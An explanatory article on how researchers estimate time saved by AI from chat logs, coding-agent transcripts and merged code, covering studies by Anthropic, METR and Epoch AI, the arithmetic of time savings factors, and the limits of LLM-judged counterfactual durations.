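# Estimating how much time AI saves from usage logs and task samples

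## What a log-based estimate of time saved is

A log-based estimate of time saved is a figure for how much faster people work because of AI, calculated from records of their work. The records may be chatbot conversations, coding agent transcripts, or finished work such as changes to a program. For each record, a researcher (or more often a language model) estimates how long the task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. Researchers then combine the savings to estimate the speedup for a person, a team or, with more assumptions, a national workforce.

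In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory applied the method to 100,000 chats with Claude, the company's AI model. In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, adapted it to 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in a month with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later used a version of it on 7,524 code changes to a public OpenAI project.

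Estimates of time saved are partly of economic interest, but AI developers and their overseers also want them because some safety frameworks set thresholds on how much AI speeds up AI research. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating research. A footnote distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. In its assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the kind the threshold describes.

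### The chain of steps

Anthropic's study has the fullest version of the method, with six steps.

1. **Sample the logs.** Anthropic drew its sample from the free and paid tiers of its chat product.
2. **Estimate time without AI**, meaning the time a competent person would need for the same task with no AI help. This falls to an *LLM judge*: a language model that receives a transcript or a code change, along with written instructions, and returns a number of hours. (Some judges also decide whether the work succeeded.)
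3. **Estimate time with AI**, the time the person spent on the task while using it. Anthropic had a judge estimate this too, from the number and complexity of the user's messages, plausible reading and typing speeds, and so on.
4. **Take the ratio** of the two durations.
5. **Weight the tasks.** People do not bring tasks to a chatbot in the proportions in which those tasks fill a working week, so a plain average over chats describes chats and not jobs. Anthropic matched each conversation to an *O\*NET task*, an entry in the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. It then weighted each entry by its share of working time in the occupation and by the occupation's share of all US wages.
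6. **Add up** the weighted gains.

The coding studies use part of the same method. METR measured time with AI from timestamps, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, and calculated only the ratio for AI-assisted work. Epoch AI had no record of hours worked. It totalled the judges' estimates for each engineer on each calendar day and looked for days that contained more work than a person could have done without AI.

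One of Anthropic's examples shows how much the weighting matters. Users finished some curriculum-planning tasks in 11 minutes that the judge estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, which makes them about 25 times faster. Suppose a teacher spends two hours (an invented figure) of a 40-hour week on this kind of work, and AI helps with nothing else. Those two hours shrink to five minutes, so the week's work takes a little over 38 hours and the teacher gets through it 1.05 times as fast. The weekly result depends heavily on how long the teacher normally spends on these tasks, which a chat log doesn't show. Anthropic filled the gap by asking Claude how many hours a week a typical worker in each occupation spends on each task.

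An O\*NET task is also much broader than the word "task" suggests. One entry for secretaries covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements and other documents. METR (2026), a note on how people change their mix of tasks once they have AI, therefore treats an entry as a group of tasks, each with its own duration and value. The judge's estimates are for particular requests, such as a memo from supplied source material. Weighting by O\*NET entry applies the saving on those requests to everything else in the group.

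### Time saving and time savings factor

Researchers report the ratio in two forms. The *time saving* is a percentage:

time saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

The *time savings factor* is the same comparison turned upside down:

time savings factor = time without AI ÷ time with AI

To get from one to the other, divide 1 by the fraction of time that remains. A saving of 80% leaves a fifth of the time, so the factor is 5. For a task that takes an hour without AI:

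| Time with AI | Time saving | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| 71 minutes | −19% | 0.84 |
| 48 minutes | 20% | 1.25 |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 2 |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 90% | 10 |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 20 |

When the saving is large, a small error in the estimated minutes a person spent with AI changes the factor a lot but barely changes the percentage. On an hour-long task, going from a 90% to a 95% saving frees only three more minutes but doubles the factor.

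Publications add some confusion by expressing time savings in different ways. Anthropic writes that Claude speeds up individual tasks "by about 80%", meaning that the time falls by 80%, a factor of 5. An 80% increase in speed would be a factor of only 1.8. METR's note on task mix gives gains as the percentage by which the factor exceeds one, so "+33%" is a factor of 1.33 and a time saving of 25%. METR (2026), an update to its trial of AI tools among open-source developers, reports a "speedup" of −18%, meaning that tasks took 18% less time, a factor of about 1.2.

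Averaging speedup factors across tasks can overstate how much faster the work got. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other, so they take 3 minutes and 21 minutes. The average saving is 80%, which is correct for the pair, since 120 minutes of work became 24, a factor of 5. But the factors for the two tasks are 20 and about 2.9, which average 11.4. That average is too high because it gives both tasks equal weight, although the 21-minute task accounts for most of the time the person still spends.

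The average saving was correct only because both tasks were equally long. If the task with the 95% saving took 10 minutes without AI and the other took 110, the two percentages would still average 80%, but the total time would fall from 120 minutes to 39, a saving of about 68% and a factor of about 3. Adding up the hours without AI and the hours with AI before dividing one total by the other avoids this error.

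Even then, the overall factor depends on whether the hours counted are those worked with AI or those worked before it. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours coding with Claude Code, which speeds up the coding by a factor of 4, and 4 hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. The day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI and took 8, so the overall factor is 2.5. Suppose instead that the researcher spent 4 hours coding and 4 hours in meetings before using AI. The coding now takes one hour, so the same day's work takes 5 hours instead of 8, and the factor is 1.6. Both calculations are correct, but the first covers four times as much coding as the second.

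### Why researchers use logs

The main advantage of logs is that they already exist. People produce them during ordinary work, on tasks they chose themselves, and a language model can process thousands of them without taking up anyone's time. Logs also cover many kinds of tasks. Anthropic contrasts its sample, which ranges from legal work and investment decisions to menu planning, with randomised trials in single domains such as customer service or software engineering.

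Trials have also become harder to run. For its second trial, METR paid developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks without AI. A growing share did not want to take part on those terms, and 30% to 50% of those it surveyed were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Surveys cost less and can reach people whose logs researchers will never see. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of American workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week, and a survey by METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in the value of the work. But respondents have to estimate for themselves how long their work would have taken without AI.

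Logs also show how large tasks are, which a count of uses does not. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses Claude for ten *pull requests* (packaged code changes that a project can accept or reject) in one day. If nine are small edits to documentation and one changes critical infrastructure, the count is close to meaningless. Estimating the hours for each one at least puts them on a common scale, and repeating the estimates on later samples can show whether people are giving the AI longer tasks.

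Chat and agent transcripts are private, so most analyses of them have come from the companies that hold them. Anthropic, for example, used a system that lets it study conversations in aggregate without exposing individual ones. Epoch AI instead sampled finished work: the pull requests that OpenAI merged into its public Codex repository, which anyone can read and analyse. But a merged pull request contains the result and little of the process. It doesn't record the hours an engineer spent steering an agent or throwing away what it wrote.

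A log-based estimate is bottom-up, adding together the time saved on individual tasks. The top-down alternative is to check whether an overall measure has begun to grow faster. For a national economy, that measure is output per hour worked, and for AI research it could be the capability of the best models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

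A top-down measure has the advantage of not requiring a theory of how task savings combine. If AI saves researchers hours that they then spend waiting for computing power, the trend in capabilities already reflects the wait. However, it is hard to attribute changes in the trend to a particular cause. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around when developers were turning to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) and to more reinforcement learning. The change in training methods could explain that acceleration by itself, and the curve alone can't distinguish its effect from that of AI tools making researchers more productive. Bottom-up estimates tie each saving to a particular use of AI, but they leave out whatever happened outside the sample.

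Kwa (2026) takes an approach between these two. It starts from the volume of output, using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, so no one has to guess how long any task takes. But an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research, and estimating the research gain requires an economic model of how coding and the rest of a researcher's work fit together.

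### The missing counterfactual

A log-based estimate of time saved compares how long a person took to do a task with AI to how long they would have taken without it. Timestamps can show roughly how long the task took with AI. The time without AI is a judgement, however good the logs are, because nobody observed the same person doing the same task that way.

A randomised trial also cannot observe the same task done both ways, since a developer who fixes a bug with AI cannot then fix it afresh without AI. Instead, it randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI and compares the average hours people take in each condition. A log has no such comparison group. Epoch AI says that it lacks this comparison and relies on noisy estimates from LLM judges instead.

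Errors in that judgement carry over into the result. Suppose a person spends an hour on a task with AI, and the judge estimates it would have taken five hours without. If the true figure is two and a half hours, the speedup factor is 2.5 rather than 5, and the time saved is 60% rather than 80%. Sampling more conversations averages out random errors, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the judge has on all of them.

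It is also unclear whose time the judge should estimate. Anthropic's instructions specify a competent professional with the necessary skills, context and tools, while METR's specify an experienced software engineer with full context. The actual user may be neither. METR notes that its staff tend to work in their specialities and so would need less time than a generic experienced engineer, which inflates the measured factor. Conversely, the professional in the judge's instructions might need two hours to draft a contract, while an amateur using AI for it would otherwise have needed a week or hired a lawyer.

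The person also might not have done the task at all without AI. Kwa gives the example of a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which METR staff now generate but would not write by hand. Suppose such a tool takes half an hour with an agent and would take ten hours without one (again, invented figures). The log-based saving is nine and a half hours, but no one would have spent ten hours on the tool. The person has instead spent half an hour on something that may have been worth only a little more than that. This largely explains why METR calls its factor a soft upper bound on the true gain, and why Epoch AI also reads its estimates as an upper bound on time saved.

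## Estimating two durations from a chat: Anthropic's 2025 study

In Anthropic's 2025 study, a language model uses the text of a chat to estimate both how many hours the task would take without AI and how many minutes it takes with AI.

The 100,000 conversations came from Free, Pro and Max users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Axios, in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), identified the company's privacy-preserving analysis tool as Clio. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) said it only ever analyses O\*NET tasks with at least 15 conversations. In a sample of 100,000, this threshold excludes any task that appears in fewer than about one in 6,700 conversations.

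Protecting users' privacy also makes the estimates harder to check. Anthropic's researchers can read a transcript if the user has given permission, for instance by sending feedback on it. But for the main sample, they can't look up what kind of legal work the judge thought would take two hours.

### The two prompts

To estimate the time without AI, Anthropic gives the judge the conversation and asks how many hours "a competent professional would need to complete the tasks done by the ...". The judge must assume the professional already has the skills, context and tools for the work.

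For the time with AI, the judge gets the conversation with a different question: how many minutes did the user spend on these tasks with the model? Anthropic lists what to consider:

- the number and complexity of the user's messages
- time spent reading Claude's replies
- time spent thinking and formulating questions
- time spent reviewing outputs and iterating
- realistic typing and reading speeds
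- time spent implementing suggestions or running code outside the conversation, if directly relevant to the task

Both prompts instruct the model to write two to five sentences of reasoning before giving its estimate. This seems to help, since reasoning first substantially improved both time estimates when Anthropic compared versions of its measures for the January edition. Anthropic dropped the step for most of the other measures.

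### From guesses to hours and dollars

Within each O\*NET task, Anthropic took the median of the judge's estimates, which limits the effect of Claude's occasional wild estimates. Anthropic mentions programming tasks that Claude judged would take a person years or valued at millions of dollars. Suppose the judge gives five conversations estimates of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 2,000 hours, the last being about a working year. The mean is about 401 hours, while the median is 1 hour.

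For the headline figures, Anthropic averaged these medians, weighting each by the number of conversations in the task. It calls the result conservative, which seems right, because a very long estimate barely affects the median even if it is correct.

To put a price on a task, Anthropic multiplied the median hours by the average hourly wage in the matching occupation, using US government data for May 2024. The average task came to about 1.4 hours and $55 of labour, or roughly $39 an hour. (Anthropic also gives a median cost of $54.)

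The dollar figure is best read as a rough measure of how substantial the work was. It covers only wages, so it leaves out the effort of finding and briefing someone to do the task. It also includes tasks nobody would have paid for. When Anthropic classified a million chats from November 2025, 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal purposes. Conversations in the education category are mostly about coursework or developing teaching materials, so a student's homework can be valued at a teacher's wage.

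### Savings of 80%, 81% and 84%

Anthropic gives three figures for the typical time saving. The median conversation had an estimated saving of 84%. The median across O\*NET tasks was 81%, counting each task once regardless of its number of conversations. The headline figure is about 80%, which is probably an average weighted by conversations, like the figures for hours and dollars.

The median across conversations can differ from the median across tasks. If ten people each save 85% of the time debugging code, one saves 75% preparing an invoice, and one saves 60% planning a menu, the median conversation saves 85% but the median task saves 75%. The real gap is much smaller, and it suggests that savings are slightly higher on the tasks people bring to Claude most often. Savings of 80%, 81% and 84% correspond to time savings factors of 5, 5.3 and 6.25.

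The differences between tasks are much larger. Most have savings between 50% and 95%, with a peak between 80% and 90%, so the factors range from about 2 to 20. Anthropic's examples cover most of that range and go a little beyond it:

| Type of work | Estimated time saving | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a curriculum | 96% | 25 |
| Compiling information from reports | about 95% | 20 |
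| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10 |
| Writing invoices, memos and other documents | 87% | 7.7 |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5 |
| Hardware issues | 56% | 2.3 |
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25 |

Anthropic says the figure for diagnostic images is low because experts can already check them quickly. The figure for compiling information is high because Claude can read and extract text much faster than a person.

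The estimated time without AI also varied a lot by occupation. Management tasks averaged 2.0 hours, legal tasks 1.8, education tasks 1.7, arts and media tasks 1.6, and food preparation tasks about half an hour. These averages cover the work people bring to a chatbot, which may not be typical of the occupation. For example, the food preparation tasks include planning a menu and pricing its items, and the management tasks include selecting investments.

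Longer tasks tend to belong to better-paid occupations (the correlation across occupation groups is 0.8), so costs vary more than hours. The average management task would cost $133 in wages, nearly 17 times the $8 for the average food preparation task, though it is only about four times as long.

### One example worked through

Curriculum development, at 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, has the largest saving of Anthropic's examples. The wage cost of $115 is 4.5 hours at about $25.50 an hour, based on the average wage of teachers. At the same rate, the 11 minutes with Claude cost less than $5. (Since Anthropic summarises each O\*NET task by its medians, the 4.5 hours and the 11 minutes don't necessarily come from the same conversation.)

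The 11 minutes probably don't cover everything the teacher has to do. Someone reading 250 words a minute could read 2,750 words in that time without typing anything. That's enough time to ask for a unit plan, skim it and request a change or two, but probably not to check the plan against the syllabus, replace the activities that won't suit the class and find the materials. If this further work takes 45 minutes, the total is 56 minutes, the saving is 79% and the factor drops from 25 to 4.8. If it takes two hours, the saving is 51% and the factor is just over 2.

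### Time the transcript doesn't show

The second prompt does ask the judge to include some of this further work, including reviewing outputs and running code outside the chat, but a transcript contains very little evidence of either. A user who pastes an error message back into the chat has clearly run the code. But if the code works, the user might spend the next hour building it into a larger program, or might close the window and never use it, and the transcript would end the same way.

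So the judge has to guess, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates can't account for checking and finishing work outside the chat. It says they might overstate the effect on productivity for this reason. It has the same concern about work that people continue in a new conversation, because the judge is given only one conversation at a time. Anthropic suggests that randomised trials may have typically found smaller savings partly because of this unseen time and partly because they tested older models.

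A small amount of unseen work would change the result. A task of average length takes 84 minutes without AI, and an 80% saving leaves about 17 minutes with it. Adding 15 minutes of work outside the chat would reduce the saving to 62%, and adding 25 minutes instead would reduce it to 50%.

With little to go on, the judge may be giving similar estimates of time with AI for every conversation. In the January edition, Anthropic reports an average of 15.4 minutes across all conversations. Software development requests averaged 15.8 minutes and help with everyday life 14.7, even though the judge thought the software requests would take much longer without AI (3.3 hours against 1.8). Or perhaps people do spend about a quarter of an hour on a chat, whatever it is about. Either way, the factor is 12.5 for software requests and 7.3 for everyday ones, and nearly all of that difference comes from the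 estimated time without AI.

### Whose hours the first prompt measures

The professional in the first prompt starts with all the relevant context. This is reasonable for someone who uses Claude in their own job, because they would know the background anyway. It's less reasonable if the alternative was to give the task to somebody else, who would need a briefing. The minutes a user spends explaining the situation to Claude also count as time with AI, while no time is counted for explaining it to the professional. This makes the estimated saving too small, and Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out hiring and communicating context could understate the gains.

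Users may also lack the professional's skills. The 20% saving on diagnostic images, for instance, is for someone who already knows how to read a scan, and it has little to do with a patient trying to understand their own. For the January edition, Anthropic had Claude estimate whether the user could have done the task alone. Claude judged that they could in 88% of conversations overall and in 82% of software development requests.

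Anthropic tried other descriptions of the worker, such as an "employee with appropriate skills", and the resulting estimates correlated strongly with each other. But every description was of a competent worker, so the test doesn't cover users who lack the skills for the task.

The prompt also refers to the tasks "done by the Assistant", which ties the estimated hours to what Claude produced. If a user wants a one-paragraph summary and Claude writes three pages, the judge is supposed to estimate how long a professional would take to write three pages. That overstates the time saved, because without AI the user would have written (or asked for) only a paragraph.

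Requests for explanations also fit the prompt badly, and they are common. In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) found that explanations were the most common main output, at 17% of conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, one of its agent products. When someone asks Claude how a mortgage works, the first prompt calls for an estimate of how long an expert would need to write the answer. But without Claude, the user would have searched the web or asked a friend, which might have taken five minutes or a whole evening.

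These problems don't all bias the estimated time without AI in the same direction, so it's hard to say how far off that estimate is for a typical user. Leaving out work done outside the chat, however, can only make the saving look too large.

### What changed in the 2026 editions

For the January edition, Anthropic applied "minimally modified" versions of both time prompts to a million Claude.ai conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025. The average time without AI was 3.1 hours, more than double the earlier 1.4 hours. Dividing this by the average time with AI, 15.4 minutes, gives a speedup of 12 times, or a time saving of 92%. Anthropic also found larger speedups on more complex requests, with about 9 times for prompts that take a high-school education to understand and 12 times for those that take a college degree.

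It is very unlikely that people's tasks doubled in length in the few weeks between the two samples, both from autumn 2025. The gap more likely comes from a difference in averaging. The 1.4 hours is an average of task medians, which limits the influence of extreme estimates. The 3.1 hours appears to be a plain average over conversations, where an estimate of several months counts in full. Estimates of time with AI are less prone to this problem, since few chats take that long, and they hardly differ between the studies. The first study's averages imply about 17 minutes, and the January figure is 15. The changes to the prompts may also have had some effect.

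The January edition included a second sample, from the interface that developers use to build Claude into their software. The averages in this sample were 1.7 hours without AI and 5 minutes with it, a factor of about 20. Each record was a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If a company's software sent the prompt automatically, there may have been no user spending time on it, and it's unclear what the 5 minutes would then refer to.

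Anthropic also began estimating whether each task succeeded, and used the success rates to reduce its earlier economy-wide productivity estimate of 1.8% a year.

In *Learning curves*, the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the average time tasks would take without AI had fallen by only about 2 minutes, or roughly 1%, by February 2026. Requests had also become slightly simpler in other ways, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations as more casual users signed up.

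The main text of the June edition contains no new figure for either duration. By then, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI, because more and more sessions consisted of long-running work by agents. These sessions also contain less evidence for the second prompt to use. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat product or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. From one message, a judge can't tell whether the user collected the result two minutes later or spent the afternoon rewriting it.

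## Measuring time saved by coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and tests the result until it has finished or needs an answer from the user. It can work for an hour on a single instruction, and the user can do something else during that hour, such as start a second agent. This makes time spent with AI harder to define for an agent than for a chat, where one person and one model take turns.

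Outside AI companies, most people still run one agent at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied a week of activity in June 2026 among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users on business plans never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11% never did, and 29% had five or more running at once at some point in the week. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 14 developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions open, typically three. One developer, who ran five or six at a time, described almost constantly answering the agents' questions or redirecting them. So people aren't necessarily free to do other things while their agents work.

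Logs record how long agents run, which can differ from how long a person spends on a task with AI. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day. (The total can exceed 24 hours because Johnston and colleagues add up the hours of agents that run at the same time.) By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research teams, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. These figures don't measure time saved, because an agent might take three hours over something an engineer could do in one, or twenty minutes over something that would take an engineer a week. In both cases, the person using the agent might have spent five minutes on the task.

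The logs are more useful for working out when the person was active. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex. Both programs save a log of each session by default, with a timestamp on every message, command and result. Session length is still a poor measure of working time. The agents took 4.3 minutes on average to handle a request, and the session then sits idle until the person's next message, which might come after lunch or the following day. Asking people for their hours has problems too. Some developers in METR's second trial found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they had often worked on something unrelated while the agent was running.

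### How METR counted the hours

For METR's transcript study, Amy Deng used typed messages as the sign that a person was working with an agent. The seven staff members generated their transcripts in January 2026, and Deng left out any that contained confidential information. She calculated one time savings factor per person per day.

Each 10-minute window in which a person typed a message counts as ten minutes of time with AI, even if they wrote to four agents in it.

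This rule can overcount or undercount the time a person spends working. It counts ten minutes for a message that took 20 seconds to type, and nothing for half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing. The errors are probably small for someone who types every few minutes, and larger for someone who writes a long plan, lets the agent work and studies the result afterwards. The rule may also count messages that no person typed, because an agent can start other sessions and send them instructions that look like a user's. Deng checked 100 randomly chosen messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious cases of this.

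Two language models produced the estimate of time without AI. GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts, replacing each stretch of the agent's work with a summary of what it had done and produced, but leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then acted as the judge. Its instructions were to count only the work needed for the "net successful output" of the session, which means it should give no time for:

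- tasks that failed, for instance because the user rejected the result
- work the user abandoned in favour of a different plan
- setting up the agent, such as writing its instruction files or finding an earlier session
- explanations of code from the same session, which engineers wouldn't need if they had written it themselves
- repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would not have

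When an agent writes a long design document, the judge is supposed to estimate the time needed to arrive at the design and ignore the time needed to write it out.

The user's minutes on all of these still count as time with AI, so a failed task lowers the factor. That seems right, because the user lost that time. Anthropic's 2025 prompts had no equivalent rule, so a chat that ended in a useless answer could still add hours to the estimated time without AI.

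The judge can only give a zero if it detects the failure. Its instructions treat a user who moves to a new topic without complaint as satisfied, though some of those users will have given up. Deng reports that the judge also tends to count a session as successful when the user quits without objecting. Because the judge reads each transcript separately, it can miss a failure that only becomes apparent in the next session, when the user tries again or undoes the work.

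### A day counted by these rules

Suppose an engineer opens two sessions in the morning, one to add an export feature and one to reorganise some tests, and a third after lunch to fix a bug. The agent's fix doesn't work, and the engineer tells it so and closes the session. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Session | Start of each window with a typed message | Judge's estimate of time without AI |
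|---|---|---|
| Export feature | 9:00, 9:20, 9:40, 10:00 | 5 hours |
| Reorganising tests | 9:20, 9:30, 9:40, 10:10 | 2.5 hours |
| Failed bug fix | 14:00, 14:10, 14:20 | 0 hours |

The two morning sessions have four windows each but share the ones at 9:20 and 9:40, so together they cover six different windows, or one hour. The failed bug fix adds half an hour to the time with AI and nothing to the time without it. The factor for the day is 7.5 hours divided by 1.5 hours, which is 5.

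Different rules or a judging error would change the factor considerably. If Deng's method counted shared windows once for each session, the time with AI would be 110 minutes and the factor 4.1. If it ignored the time spent on failed tasks, the factor would be 7.5. If the judge mistook the bug fix for a success worth three hours, the factor would be 7.

The engineer typed nothing between 9:10 and 9:20 or between 9:50 and 10:00, so these 20 minutes don't count. If the engineer spent them reading the agents' plans, the factor should be 4.1 instead of 5. If the engineer also spent an hour that afternoon checking the export feature line by line in a code editor, it should be about 2.6. METR's transcripts, like Anthropic's chats, don't show this work, but the timestamps do rule out large errors in the judge's estimate of the time between messages.

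### Factors from 1.5 to 13

Deng estimates a time savings factor between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the person. The best estimates for the seven staff range from 2.1 to 11.6. The wider range appears to account for day-to-day variation, which Deng estimated by repeatedly resampling each person's daily factors.

| Staff member | Main agents running at once (average) | Hours per active day with Claude Code | Active days | Time savings factor |
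|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 26 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 19 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 18 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 11 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 20 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 11 | 2.1 |

People differed even more in total output than in the factor, because those with the highest factors also tended to use Claude Code for longer. Multiplying the hours by the factor gives roughly how long the judge thought a typical active day's work would have taken without AI. The result is under three hours for G and about 130 hours for A, which is more than three 40-hour weeks of an experienced engineer's work, every day for 26 days. It is hard to believe that METR would otherwise have paid for that much engineering, so A probably would not have done a lot of this work without AI.

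A also ran the most agents at once, averaging 2.32, while the other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. These averages cover only periods with at least one active session and count only the main agents, which a person deals with directly. Including the subagents that a main agent can launch to do part of its work raises A's average to 2.74 and the others' to between 1.07 and 1.57.

A's habits help explain how someone can reach a factor of 11.6. A often has ten or more terminal sessions open and keeps separate working copies of the same project, so that agents can prepare several pull requests without interfering with each other. A also writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work before an agent starts. Some agents then run for one to three hours or more on their own while A starts others. Under Deng's rules, those hours count as A's time only during the windows in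 which A types.

Running more agents should raise the factor, since the same window of a person's time can contribute to several tasks. Dividing each person's factor by their average number of main agents gives a range from about 2 for G to 5 for A, whereas everyone would have the same result if output rose in proportion to the number of agents. So either concurrency is only part of the explanation, or the people who run more agents also differ in other ways, such as how well they plan or which projects they work on. A sample of seven people is too small to tell which, and Deng says that the data can't establish causality. The extra tasks someone takes on because an agent is free may also be less valuable than the ones they would have chosen first.

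METR's 2025 trial had developers work on one issue at a time, so they couldn't run agents in parallel. Deng suggests that such trials may understate what AI can do for people who would normally use it, and that future trials should let people work on several issues at once or give them larger issues that they can divide among agents.

A few extraordinary sessions could also have produced A's high factor, so Deng calculated a separate factor for each of A's transcripts. Deng divided shared windows evenly, so if A typed in *n* sessions during a window, each session got 10/*n* minutes. In the invented day above, the export feature would get 10 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 30 minutes, and so would the tests. Deng left out sessions in which A hadn't typed anything and those that the judge estimated would take less than ten minutes without AI.

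The mean and median of the remaining factors were fairly close, so outliers don't seem to be responsible, though some factors were very high. The highest was 196, from a session in which A sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes without AI, so A spent only about four minutes on the session. A full window would have been ten minutes, so A must have been typing in other sessions as well.

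The study was published in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, as *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. Deng treats the factor as an upper bound partly because the judge tended to give longer estimates than the staff did. But Deng calls the bound "soft" because the transcripts cover only Claude Code. Someone who saved even more time on other work, for instance by using a chatbot for two hours a day, could have a higher factor overall. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the seven staff in the study. The ten-minute windows could also make the factor too low for someone who sends an occasional quick message and then goes back to other work.

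### Epoch AI's study of merged code

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to code that OpenAI had accepted into its public Codex repository. OpenAI merges each pull request as a single commit with the request's number in the title, so merged requests are easy to count. Between April 2025 and mid-June 2026, OpenAI merged 7,524 pull requests from 497 accounts. Epoch AI focused on 41 core contributors, whom GitHub lists as collaborators with permission to change the code directly.

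Three judges (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long one experienced engineer would take to reproduce each change without AI. They saw the title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, the original commit messages and a sample of the code. Epoch AI told them to include time spent designing, testing and debugging, but not time spent in meetings or waiting for automated checks or a reviewer. It used the median of the three estimates. It also removed six pull requests that brought in code from elsewhere or restored previously merged code that engineers had removed, because the judges would have counted the time needed to write all that code again.

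Epoch AI then worked out how much of this work each person had done each day by dividing the estimated hours for each pull request evenly among the dates of its commits. Suppose an engineer makes commits on Monday and Tuesday for a change that the judges estimated at 30 hours, and also makes a 10-hour change on Tuesday. Monday gets 15 hours and Tuesday gets 25. Epoch AI calls each combination of a person and a date a contributor-day, and this engineer's Tuesday would be a contributor-day with at least 24 hours of unaided work.

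| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours of unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the headline comparison, the share of contributor-days that reached 24 hours rose from 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8.2% a year later. The first figure is only two days out of 101, with a 90% interval from 0.7% to 5.8%, so the dip to 0.7% in the following quarter could easily be chance. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline because it has exactly 1,000 contributor-days, about nine of which reached 24 hours. In the second quarter of 2026, about 69 out of 844 did, roughly nine times the rate.

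The fall from 14.9% to 7.1% in the share of days with at least 12 hours is harder to attribute to chance, because the 90% intervals don't overlap. Epoch AI doesn't explain it. OpenAI had only just released the project, and engineers may work in larger pieces when they write a new program than when they maintain an existing one. If so, these percentages can change with the kind of work even when AI hasn't changed. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because Epoch AI treats every contributor-day as independent even though they all come from the same 41 people. One engineer who starts running many agents could add a lot of 24-hour days in a quarter.

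OpenAI's usage data show a similar trend toward larger tasks among ordinary users. Johnston and colleagues had a judge estimate how long an experienced person would need for the requests sent by a small sample of individual Codex users. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. This evidence is limited because the judge estimated the size of each request whether or not Codex completed it, and because a user who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one. The paper also doesn't compare these estimates with the time users spent, so the time saved can't be calculated from them.

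### What finished code leaves out

Using merged pull requests avoids having to judge from a transcript whether the user was satisfied, because somebody at OpenAI accepted every change in the sample. Acceptance is a stricter test than checking that the code works. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for a coding benchmark, and found that roughly half of those that passed the automated tests weren't good enough to merge.

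Epoch AI also published its prompt, so a sceptic can run a different judge on the same public code. A pull request contains the finished change regardless of which tools the engineer used, while Deng's transcripts omit anything METR's staff did with another agent. But work done entirely by hand looks the same in a pull request as work done by an agent. If engineers moved to the Codex project from other projects, or worked longer hours, their daily totals would rise without any help from AI.

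The bigger limitation is that Epoch AI has no record of hours worked, so it can't calculate a time savings factor. Its 24-hour threshold partly makes up for this. If the judges are right that a day's output would take at least 24 hours by hand, AI (or something else) must have sped the engineer up, however long the engineer worked that day. For a 10-hour working day, the factor would be at least 2.4. Days below the threshold are much less informative. Output that would take six hours unaided might have taken the engineer one hour or ten, and the engineer may have spent the rest of the day on private OpenAI code that the repository doesn't contain.

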